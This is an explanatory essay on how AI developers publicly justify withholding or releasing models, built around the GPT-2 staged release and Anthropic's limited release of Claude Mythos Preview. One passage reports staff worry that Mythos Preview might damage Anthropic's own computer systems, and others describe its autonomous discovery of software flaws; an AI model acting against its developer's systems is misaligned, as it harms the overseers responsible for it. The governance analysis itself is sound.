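# Public justification of AI release and withholding decisions, and whether it earns trust

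## What is a public justification of a release decision, and what would make it adequate?

A release decision is a company's choice about who may use an AI model it has trained. The company can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to selected customers, open it to anyone online, or publish the model itself for others to copy. A public justification is a statement of reasons that the people affected by a decision can examine and dispute. Developers have argued over release decisions in public since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 and published its reasons.

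A public justification must be open to dispute by the people the decision affects. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished reasoning that someone does alone from argument that addresses those affected and lets them reply. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) takes up this distinction for AI, along with a "soft" version of Habermas's demand, in which the decision-maker works out in advance what objections the affected people would raise. Habermas himself wanted an actual exchange, so by his standard an internal memo is not a public justification, however sound its reasoning, and a blog post that anticipates objections is only part of one.

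A release decision raises three separate questions that people often treat as one: whether the decision was right, whether the developer justified it well, and whether anyone accepted it. A developer might withhold a model that would have done no harm, yet give careful reasons and convince nearly everyone. Another might be right to withhold a model but explain the decision badly and fail to convince people.

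### From internal use to open weights

The most closed arrangement is internal use, where only the developer's own staff can use the model. Under restricted access, chosen organisations or people may use it on conditions. A public service is open to anyone who signs up, either through a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer still runs the model on its own computers, so it can monitor requests, limit them and block users. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that the model learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. The developer then loses control over how the model is used and cannot recall the copies.

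Withholding means keeping all or part of a finished model from general use, temporarily or permanently. It includes both internal use and restricted access. Developers also widen access gradually through staged releases, in which they publish weaker versions first or admit users in batches, and watch for harm between steps.

In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, examined how risk changes along this range. It drew on working groups, interviews and a survey of AI labs, think tanks and universities. IST concluded that the risk of malicious use rises with access, while the risk of reinforcing social bias goes up and down with no clear trend. These findings are expert judgements rather than counts of harm, and the people consulted included AI developers.

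Releasing a model does not mean that everyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides access into resourcing (the computers and money that a user needs), technical usability and utility. By its figures from early 2025, running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines required at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or some $200,000 before the cost of servers. At the model's original numerical precision, the figure rose to $300,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights its developer Anthropic kept private, cost $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. A student could therefore afford to use Claude but not to host Llama, though hosting companies also sold access to Llama by the token.

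A chat interface also lets people without technical training use a model, and some of those people are criminals. The company that runs the interface can block them, but nobody can block someone using a copy on a private machine. A developer that publishes weights "for everyone" has therefore said little about who will benefit or who will be exposed to harm. To justify the release, it has to identify particular groups and what they will be able to do.

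### The parts of a justification

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company, publishes the following about Heron, an invented model:

> Heron finds security flaws in common software far better than any of our earlier models. In the wrong hands it could endanger hospitals and banks. We are therefore giving it to forty selected security firms, and we will revisit this decision as our safeguards improve.

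A reader can divide a public justification of a release decision into five parts: the risk or benefit claimed, the evidence for it, the alternatives considered, who decided, and what would change the decision.

Larkfield names a risk but not the benefit forgone. A hospital's own technicians could have used Heron to find the flaws before an attacker did. As evidence, Larkfield compares Heron with its own earlier models, but it should compare Heron with what attackers can already get, including free tools and other companies' models, because Heron is dangerous to the extent that it adds to these. Larkfield mentions no alternatives, although it could have offered a public version that refuses to write attack code, or given software makers ninety days to repair the flaws before a wider release. "We" might mean a safety team, the chief executive or the sales department, and nobody outside knows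 how the forty firms were chosen. Larkfield gives no test or date for changing the decision, only "as our safeguards improve," so nobody could show that it had broken its word.

A fuller announcement might go like this. Heron broke into 31 of 50 test systems, compared with 6 for the best model that anyone can download. Larkfield tried a public version with a filter, and hired testers got past the filter in two days. A committee with two outside members voted five to two for restriction, and the dissenters published their reasons. Larkfield will widen access once the filter withstands a month of outside attack. If that has not happened in six months, Larkfield will report again.

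Critics can now object that the fifty test systems were out of date, or that a month is too long. But a good justification doesn't make the decision correct. Heron might turn out to be useless against real hospitals, in which case Larkfield's decision would have been a mistake even though it was well justified.

### Trust and acceptance

Most research on trust in organisations starts from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). In this model, trust is the willingness to rely on someone and bear the risk of being let down, and it depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) summarises ability as being capable of doing what others expect, benevolence as intending to do it, and integrity as holding to principles consistently enough for others to count on it.

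People can rate a developer highly on one quality and poorly on another. A security firm may be sure that Larkfield's engineers test well but doubt the company's goodwill, because Larkfield charges the forty firms for access and scarcity makes a product look powerful. The firm will judge Larkfield's integrity by its record, including whether it kept its last promise to widen access. The test results in the fuller announcement are mostly evidence of ability, so they may not reassure a reader who doubts Larkfield's motives.

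Accepting a decision means going along with it or judging it legitimate, and a person can do either without trusting the decider. For example, a technician at a hospital outside the forty firms may think that Larkfield restricted Heron to drive up its price, but live with the decision because the hospital's records system runs on another Larkfield model and switching would take a year. A person can also trust the decider without accepting the decision. The technician's colleague might think that Larkfield tests honestly and means well, and still campaign to overturn a decision that left hospitals out.

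Knowles and Richards think the public is in a similar position to the technician with AI in general. Most people use AI because other organisations have built it into unavoidable services, rather than because they chose it. Public distrust therefore does not lead to lost sales, so a developer's growing number of users is weak evidence that people trust the developer.

The technician has merely resigned herself, but someone else might accept a decision in a stronger sense. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, a paper on the ethics of digital health, distinguishes between regarding a decision as right and regarding it as legitimate, meaning that the proper body made it in the proper way. For example, someone who thinks a defendant is guilty can still accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial. A developer that cannot persuade everyone of its view of the risk might hope for this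 kind of acceptance, but what would it have to do to deserve it?

### Four conditions from healthcare rationing

The best-known answer comes from American health insurance in the 1990s. Private health plans were refusing to pay for some treatments, and patients suspected that the only reason was money. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin set out conditions under which people could accept such refusals as legitimate, and called these conditions "accountability for reasonableness".

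They turned to procedure because they saw no prospect of agreement on principles. In *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, Daniels gives the example of two patients who will each die within a week without a heart transplant. With a transplant, Alice can expect to live two years and Betty twenty. Giving the heart to Betty produces the better outcome, but Alice can fairly ask why she should give up her only chance. In another of his cases, Oregon's 1990 ranking of treatments put capping teeth above removing an appendix, because the state could cap a great many teeth for the cost of one appendectomy, about $4,000. Most people find the ranking absurd, yet there is no agreed rule for when many small benefits outweigh one large one. Release decisions raise the same difficulty, since a capable model may save millions of people an hour a week and also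 give a handful of people the means to do great damage.

Daniels developed the four conditions for decisions about whether to cover new medical technologies. The table pairs each condition with a corresponding question about a model.

| Condition | For a health plan | For a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The public can see the coverage decision and its rationale | Has the developer published the decision and the grounds on which it acted? |
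| Relevance | The rationale rests on evidence, reasons and principles that managers, clinicians, patients and consumers can all agree are relevant | Could users, outside researchers and people exposed to the risk accept these as the right kind of reasons? |
| Appeal | People can challenge the decision, and the plan can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments | Can those refused access, or those put at risk, contest the decision and get an answer? |
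| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the plan meets the other three | Does anyone hold the developer to this? |

Daniels argues that published rationales build up over time into something like case law, so outsiders can check whether an institution treats like cases alike. If Larkfield restricted Heron this year and freely released a more dangerous model the next, outsiders could see the inconsistency in the published record. Daniels (2000) states the demand for publicity strongly in *Accountability for reasonableness*: "There must be no secrets where justice is involved".

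A decision can meet the relevance condition even if some people disagree with it, because people who accept the same reasons as relevant may weigh them differently. Those who lose can still dislike the decision, but on this view they cannot call it unreasonable, because it rests on reasons they accept as relevant.

Someone other than the original decision-maker must hear an appeal. For private companies, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a structurally separate internal appeals unit, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. The company must not be able to choose which cases the reviewers hear, the reviewers must see the record, and a successful challenge must have a visible route to a remedy. An email address for feedback on Heron would meet none of these requirements. However, in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update on how health systems had used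 the framework, Daniels and Sabin (2008) say that the form of the procedure should depend on the institution.

Philosophers of health policy have criticized the relevance condition in particular. *Legitimate allocation of public healthcare* argues that it does not enable institutions to tell relevant reasons from irrelevant ones in general, and *The ethical canary* reports the same complaint of indeterminacy, along with practical difficulties. The problem is probably worse for AI. Daniels could appeal to a shared purpose: members join a health plan to have their needs met out of a limited budget, and a reason is relevant if it bears on doing that fairly. A developer, its investors, its customers and the strangers its model might harm have no comparable shared purpose, so they would dispute whether "our rival will release one anyway" is a relevant reason.

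Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) point out in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* that the conditions also omit public participation, which many people would expect them to include. Daniels holds that lay members of a panel cannot speak for wider groups that did not elect them and cannot recall them, though they may raise reasons that experts would miss. A developer could therefore satisfy all four conditions without consulting the public beforehand.

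People sometimes accept decisions that don't meet all four conditions. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* examined an Israeli committee that allocates public healthcare resources. No statute required the committee to publish its decisions or rationales in 1999, 2010 or 2019, yet support for its authority in public discourse was stable. The study attributes that support mainly to the committee's professional focus and objectivity, and to its transparency. The four conditions are for judging whether an institution deserves support, which this finding does not establish. The finding also comes from one public body in one country, with no product to sell.

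### Lazar's duty of explanation

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, also argues for a duty to explain in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), but he starts from power. He defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Such power is suspect even when its holder uses it well, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, places some above others, and keeps people from deciding together about their shared life. Justifying it therefore depends on what the power is used for, how it is used (by known rules, applied consistently and open to challenge), and who gave its holder the right to use it, not only on whether the result is good.

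People need explanations because they cannot hold anyone to rules if they cannot tell whether that person is following them, and they cannot meaningfully authorise something they know nothing about. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record of the result. One of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. You cannot check the appointment, so Lazar argues that the town has failed to give the constable authority over you. He concludes that the powerful owe explanations chiefly to the political community as a whole, and only partly to the individuals subject to their power. The explanation should let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether the powerful are acting legitimately and with proper authority.

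This demands more than a sound argument. Lazar calls a statement of why an act was permissible a "mere justification" and says that it settles only the question of what. Larkfield's test results address that question, while the committee, its vote and its rule for choosing the forty firms address the question of how. The length of a disclosure is a poor guide to how well it answers either question. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page system card (a report on risks and safeguards) but, as Lazar notes, disclosed neither the training data nor the number of parameters.

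Lazar argues that institutions can explain themselves even to a sceptic who doubts that stated reasons are ever the real ones, because the explanation need not depend on what anyone privately thought. They can show which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale someone put forward at the time, and whether the people who decided had the authority to do so.

Lazar was writing about power that governments and companies exercise through AI systems, as when Australia's welfare agency sent out automated debt notices. His thesis applies in full only where the stakes are high and someone governs, meaning that they settle and enforce the norms by which an institution functions. Publishing or withholding a model is not obviously governing. For example, a company doesn't govern anyone by declining to sell a mediocre chatbot. Larkfield is a harder case because its choice of forty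 firms shapes the options of every hospital left out, and the hospitals have no similar power over Larkfield.

If the argument does extend to high-stakes releases, developers lack the authority to decide on them alone. Lazar grounds the right to govern in democratic authorisation, and no electorate has asked Larkfield to decide who may have Heron. Better announcements would improve Larkfield's answers to the "what" and "how" questions, but an answer to the "who" question would have to come from a legislature or a body accountable to one.

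### Do private firms owe anyone reasons?

A carmaker can discontinue a model without publishing its reasons, and customers who object can buy another brand. On the view that the same applies to Larkfield, it owes its shareholders an explanation and everyone else only what the law requires.

The comparison assumes that customers can judge the product and that they bear its risks. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, dispute both assumptions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that buyers cannot assess the safety of a complex model any more than passengers can assess aviation software, so they cannot reward the safer company. The harm may also fall on people who did not buy the product. Their example is Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 vehicles for a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the occupants.

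Daniels and Sabin (1998) met the same objection in health insurance. *The Ethics of Accountability in Managed Care Reform* describes "market accountability", under which a health plan's limits are legitimate if the plan informs its customers and they choose to stay. Daniels and Sabin held that consumers had too little choice for staying with a plan to make its limits legitimate. Lazar adds that consent counts only where people have a reasonable alternative, and that one person's consent cannot bind a third party who shares the burden.

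These replies are stronger for a decision to release than for a decision to withhold. The pedestrian never agreed to the faulty brakes, whereas someone who cannot buy Heron has lost only something Larkfield was never obliged to offer. The objection therefore keeps some force when a system is withheld, until the restriction starts to favour some hospitals over others. The argument of Askell and colleagues also needs a further step to establish a duty to publish reasons. They show that markets alone may supply too little safety, which supports liability law and regulation at least as well.

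### When the reasons are themselves dangerous

Larkfield could prove its claim about Heron beyond doubt by publishing the flaws Heron found and how it found them, but that would give attackers what Larkfield was trying to keep from them by withholding the model. Attackers can learn where to look from even a partial account. Daniels designed the ban on secrets for insurers, whose rationales seldom help anyone commit a crime, so it needs some adjustment to fit this case.

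Lazar accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary and that other considerations can override the demand for explanation. He also thinks that secrecy and explanation conflict less than they seem to, because the explanation is owed to the community, which has representatives who can hear it in private. An army should explain its targeting software to elected overseers in a secure setting, not to the enemy, and the duty to explain is no weaker because the setting is private. For Larkfield, that would mean publishing the number and severity of the flaws, the design of the tests and the names of the outside testers, and showing the flaws themselves only to people with the clearance and the skill to assess them.

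A drawback of this arrangement is that most citizens would learn only that somebody had checked, so they would have to trust the checkers. This is consistent with Knowles and Richards's argument that the public trusts institutions through rules and visible sanctions and cannot inspect each system for itself. But the arrangement requires overseers who understand the evidence and do not depend on Larkfield for their information.

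Lazar's discussion of medicine suggests how much secrecy people should accept. Patients reasonably take drugs that nobody can fully explain because trials show that the drugs work, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. A withheld model has little of this support. Nobody has counted the attacks that Heron would have made possible, and Larkfield profits from Heron's reputation for danger. Because Larkfield withheld the weights, outsiders can test the claim that Heron is exceptionally good at finding flaws only by examining what Larkfield chooses to show.

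## Did OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-2 persuade anyone?

OpenAI, a research lab, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model predicted the next word of a text, and could write a page or more of coherent prose from a few opening lines. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Labs usually published such models in full, but OpenAI released only a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, and withheld the full model, the training code and the training data (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

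OpenAI's main reason was the risk of misuse, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam. Its second reason was that AI researchers would eventually have to decide what was safe to publish, a question that biologists and computer security specialists had long debated, and GPT-2 could serve as a trial run. OpenAI admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give people time to talk.

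OpenAI gave the first of the five parts of a justification, a description of the risk, and was frank about its doubts. Its evidence was a set of sample texts hand-picked by staff and an estimate that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. It reported no test of whether a spammer or propagandist would gain anything from the model. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but named no finding that would lead it to release what it had withheld.

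### Nine months of staged release

In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", and by November it had published four versions of increasing size.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | OpenAI's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Researchers could experiment with a small model |
| May | 355 million | Much less risk than the full model, and many groups could already build an equivalent |
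| August | 774 million | Research with outside partners on misuse and benefits |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Little gain in credibility over the August version, no strong evidence of misuse, and a need for research on detection |

OpenAI gave four outside institutions early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. At one of them, Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 articles they read, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious, but it still published the 774-million-parameter version and expected to release the full model within months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI also judged staged release and research partnerships worth repeating.

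In November OpenAI cited a Cornell survey in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The full release therefore added little, only 0.19 points, but the August release had already added 0.65. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can reach any level of risk through a series of small increases.

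OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate, but its own detector caught only about 95 per cent of the full model's output. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not see everything. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

OpenAI wrote in November that it had kept to its original plan even though others had released larger models since August. A senior employee later conceded in an interview that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. The company had been more open in May, when it named replication by others as a factor.

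### The objections

Jack Clark, who led policy at OpenAI in 2019, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that people saw the decision as strange marketing, or as an affront to academic norms from a lab with "open" in its name. He said some thought the staff were simply young and out of their depth.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, but it criticized the justification. It said OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, so outsiders could not tell how dangerous the model was. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, went further, arguing in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious user. In the best-known sample, a story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals appear to have one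 horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Zhang later corrected the article because he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to the samples OpenAI had picked.

EFF's complaint has held up better than Zhang's. The studies at Cornell and Middlebury supplied some of the missing evidence, but only months after OpenAI had asked people to accept its decision. Clark now largely agrees with EFF on this. He writes that OpenAI compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation, and that this made its thinking harder to trust.

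Other critics said that withholding was futile because anyone competent could copy the model. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a machine learning teaching and research group, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that training an equivalent would take 80 graphics processors for a month and cost about $50,000, or perhaps double with trial and error. He thought someone willing to wait ten months could do it for around $20,000. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. However, OpenAI had claimed only to be buying time, and six months passed before anyone published a model of similar strength.

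OpenAI had also called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes once the maker has fixed it. EFF pointed out that no maker could fix people's readiness to believe a fake article, and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing. Security researchers at the software company Elastic, in *Why we release our security research*, likewise described such deception as an attack on human perception, which no software patch can stop. The analogy fails for the reasons EFF gave, though a delay can still be useful if people spend it building detectors or learning to be sceptical. OpenAI's later term, "staged release", described its policy better.

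Researchers who wanted to study the model made the complaint with the most practical consequences. OpenAI had let journalists try the full version before most scientists could, and one of the resulting articles had a headline about bracing for the robot apocalypse. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics full access. Zhang argued that a field has to be able to check extraordinary claims, and that people believed OpenAI's claims only because of its earlier open work.

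Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, recalled that OpenAI offered his group only a demonstration of a smaller version of GPT-2, which was no use for their planned research. The group built its own model, Grover, to generate and detect fake news. OpenAI's restrictions thus led to a model of the kind it had hoped to delay. Zellers believed that studying such models was the way to find defences against them. Another researcher doubted that this was true in general, since wide access to early nuclear technology would not have produced a defence against nuclear weapons.

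Many critics also thought that OpenAI wanted publicity. It had briefed the press, its announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, and during 2019 it was moving away from its non-profit origins and raising capital. Later interviews with OpenAI's staff partly support the critics. The staff had wanted to make a symbolic stand on publication, and when Google researchers mentioned in January that their own work might generate long, realistic articles, OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the subject first. But they also described growing alarm inside the lab as one of them generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on a laptop. And almost a year earlier, OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing. Seeking attention doesn't by itself show what OpenAI's motive was, because a lab that wants people to take a risk seriously also has to draw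 attention to its own work.

### Howard's partial defence

Howard had been warning about language models for some time and had helped develop the methods behind them. He thought academics who dismissed GPT-2 as a larger version of an old model had missed the point, because showing that something is possible is often the hard part. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed.

He partly defended the decision to withhold the model, but concluded, "Frankly, I don't know." Withholding gave people a couple of months to prepare, and he did not want AI researchers to get used to "zero-day" threats, a security term for attacks that arrive before anyone can defend against them. But he thought a foreign government was most likely to abuse the model, and it could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who would have to resist its propaganda could not.

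The Gradient also published a firmer defence of withholding the model, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in reply to Zhang. Zhang had argued that society coped with Photoshop because everyone knows that photographs can be faked, so publicity would protect people from GPT-2 better than secrecy. The reply objected that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang did allow that a short delay might sometimes be wise, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date, which the February announcement lacked.

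### Two replications

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He had spent about 200 hours on the project, using free computing from Google that he valued at around $43,000. He suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed, and the company's warnings had made copying the model more tempting to him.

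By the next day, Leahy was talking with Clark and two of GPT-2's creators on a call that lasted about an hour. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, including the lessons of Russian propaganda during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy was reassured to learn how much OpenAI had debated the decision internally, and he became somewhat more worried about misuse, but he still intended to publish.

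Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of superhuman AI. Shlegeris did not think GPT-2 itself would do much harm, but he argued that a later model might, and that researchers needed to establish beforehand that a lab could take its time over a release. This persuaded Leahy, who explained his reversal in an essay, "The Hacker Learns to Trust". He wrote that researchers should be able to delay a release without facing ridicule, even if their fears turn out to be wrong.

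OpenAI had given a version of this reason in February, but had put misuse first. Leahy found the misuse argument insufficient, even when Clark made it to him in person. He accepted the argument about norms from someone who did not work for OpenAI. He might have been harder to persuade if his copy had been better. In an *Addendum* to the essay, he reported that GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy 109.47 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Lower scores are better. He doubted that his copy was as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released, but he still thought that someone could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and that publishing it would undermine his message.

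Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their copy of GPT-2 in August, two days after OpenAI had written that no model of that size was yet public. Its test results were mostly close to the original's. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that delaying release could work only if such models were hard to copy, and that two students with no experience of language modelling had copied one with about $50,000 worth of computing. They also cited Grover as evidence that large language models were the best tools for catching machine-written text. They acknowledged the danger of misuse but thought that release would help to counter it.

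The students had originally wanted to study GPT-2 itself. They wrote to its creators several times with technical questions and got no answer, and they did not discuss their plan with OpenAI's policy staff. A phone call might not have stopped them, since OpenAI's call had not stopped Leahy. Shlegeris's argument might have had a better chance, because it did not depend on GPT-2 being either dangerous or hard to copy. In their published reasons, the students discussed misuse but not norms.

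### Going along without agreeing

Several companies followed OpenAI's timetable without sharing its view of the risk. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news, but released only a small version of its own model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. An employee of Hugging Face, which publishes open AI software, said that releasing a large model first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work the company had borrowed from. Nvidia, the chipmaker, trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and kept the parameters private. An OpenAI staff member attributed this to fear of bad press.

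Counting these companies as persuaded would overstate how well OpenAI's reasons worked. Companies could also enforce restraint because they reviewed research before publication and could block it, while university departments had little power to stop a researcher from publishing.

Later interviews with AI researchers and lab staff help explain why so many researchers remained unconvinced. Some regarded a trained model as knowledge, and knowledge as good for the world almost by definition. The most senior researcher at one large industry lab could not imagine building a model that would do more harm than good. Others, including a professor who pointed out that you can stab someone in the eye with a pen, accepted that people would misuse models but thought preventing this was the job of governments.

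These people denied that a lab should decide what to publish by predicting how it would affect society, so better evidence about GPT-2 would not have satisfied them. In the terms Daniels and Sabin used for health insurance, they rejected OpenAI's reason as irrelevant. Interviewees also disagreed about who could judge the risk. Many researchers considered it a scientific question that they could answer by experimenting with the model. An OpenAI policy researcher replied that AI specialists had no idea how someone might use GPT-2 to topple a government in East Africa, but that disinformation experts did.

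Some researchers who thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model still objected to it taking its warning straight to the newspapers. AI researchers generally played down the pace of progress in public because they feared that exaggerated hopes would end in disappointment and lost funding. The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of reasons specialists held, but not of how common each reason was, and they provide little information about anyone outside the field.

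Salesforce, a business software company, tried to justify its own release differently. In September 2019 it published CTRL, a language model slightly larger than GPT-2. It wrote that it had sought outside review from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities, to bring in values from across society. But the Partnership's staff had supplied a list of questions and made no recommendation for or against release. The member organisations took no part, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

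### Later judgements

By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, some of the technology press found the episode funny, as in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The decision still divides people who were at OpenAI when it was made. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, the company's former policy lead, accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about the GPT-2 launch in the company's new account of its approach to safety (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

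Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, gave the fullest reassessment in 2024. He writes that every misuse on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later, and that the effects so far had been milder than he expected. OpenAI had imagined what a malicious lab as skilled as itself might do, and there are few such organisations. Misuse spread when the tools became simple enough for anyone to use. OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use, which was filling the web with low-grade text to make money.

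Clark also suspects that the slow release backfired. He thinks fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it right away, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's attraction to a forbidden model fits this view, and so do Grover and the Brown copy, which both began with researchers who could not get the access they wanted. But some companies held back because OpenAI had. Google, which gave computing power to Leahy and the Brown students, also had a commercial reason to help people train large models on its chips, whether or not OpenAI released GPT-2.

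Clark is more convincing about how long any lab could have contained the model. He estimates that training GPT-2 cost $50,000 to $100,000 in 2019 and $250 to $500 five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the cost at around $20 for a model of that class. Withholding could never have kept such a model out of other people's hands for more than a few years. A nine-month delay could still have been useful, but because any delay was temporary, OpenAI needed to say what people should do with the time.

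The effect of OpenAI's explanation on any of this is hard to isolate because the company gave its reasons, restricted access and briefed journalists all at once, and anger about one spread to the others. Microsoft and Google withheld language models in early 2020 with much less public explanation, but they are a poor comparison because OpenAI had by then changed what researchers expected. GPT-2 also had no paying customers who might have stayed or left because of the decision.

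Leahy's reversal is the best evidence that a reason changed what someone did, because he heard two arguments within days of each other and acted on the second. He had publicly asked people to change his mind, and he heard both arguments in conversations where he could respond. Most readers of OpenAI's announcement had only the published text, and its main argument, about misuse, was the one that did not persuade Leahy.

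## Did Anthropic's longer case for holding back Claude Mythos Preview fare better?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not offer the model to the public. Like OpenAI with GPT-2, it asked people to accept that a finished model was too dangerous for general use. It gave them far more to examine than OpenAI had, including a system card of over 240 pages and the names of programs in which the model had found serious flaws. Some close readers concluded that the danger was real, while others found gaps in the evidence and thought Anthropic was advertising.

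### The argument of April 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview briefly describes how the company decided to hold the model back. Staff saw early in training that the model would probably be very capable. They worried that it might damage Anthropic's own computer systems, so for the first time they spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance.

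Anthropic then argued that this skill helps both defenders and attackers find flaws, whether to repair them or to break in. General access would have helped attackers too, so Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because if a model helps both sides equally, giving it to everyone might leave the balance unchanged. The argument also needs the premise that defenders are slower, because they have to write a repair, test it and get people to install it, while an attacker needs only one way in. Anthropic came close to stating this premise in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its partner programme, which warned that similar abilities would soon spread to other developers and that defending the world's computer infrastructure might take years.

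The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and its terms restricted everyone to cybersecurity work. It gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised up to $100 million of free use and a report within 90 days on what it had learned.

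Anthropic also said what would change its decision, which OpenAI had not done in February 2019. It wanted to eventually offer models of this class to all its users, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. But it did not say how well they would have to work, or who outside the company would judge them. It was vaguest about who had made the decision, using only "we" in the system card.

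### A decision that the company's policy did not require

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic had adopted the policy's third version in February, the month its staff began using Mythos Preview. In the card it applied the policy to four dangers: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, harmful behaviour by the model itself, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

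Readers therefore learned from one document that catastrophic risks were low and that the model was too dangerous to release. Both statements can be true, because the policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilising of global systems. But it is hard to tell which cyberattacks would qualify. When Anthropic added partners in June, it estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

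In *Claude Mythos*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz found it alarming that applying the policy had not revealed the danger. Mowshowitz had already complained that the policy's new version did not make cyberattacks a major category, and thought the omission strange because Anthropic knew about Mythos when it issued it. Mowshowitz was also somewhat reassured that Anthropic had held the model back without a rule requiring it. On this view, everything depends on whether the company's judgement can be trusted, since a company with good judgement will act sensibly anyway and the policy won't protect anyone from a company that lacks it.

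Some harsher readers thought Anthropic had rewritten the policy so that it could no longer block any release, which would make the footnote an admission that the rules had no force. Others saw nothing sinister, because they thought the policy covers the dangers of increasingly powerful general systems, Mythos Preview had passed that assessment, and Anthropic had handled a separate, more specific danger by other means. One suggestion was that Anthropic had deliberately left cyberattacks out of the policy because it already planned to deal with them through something like Glasswing.

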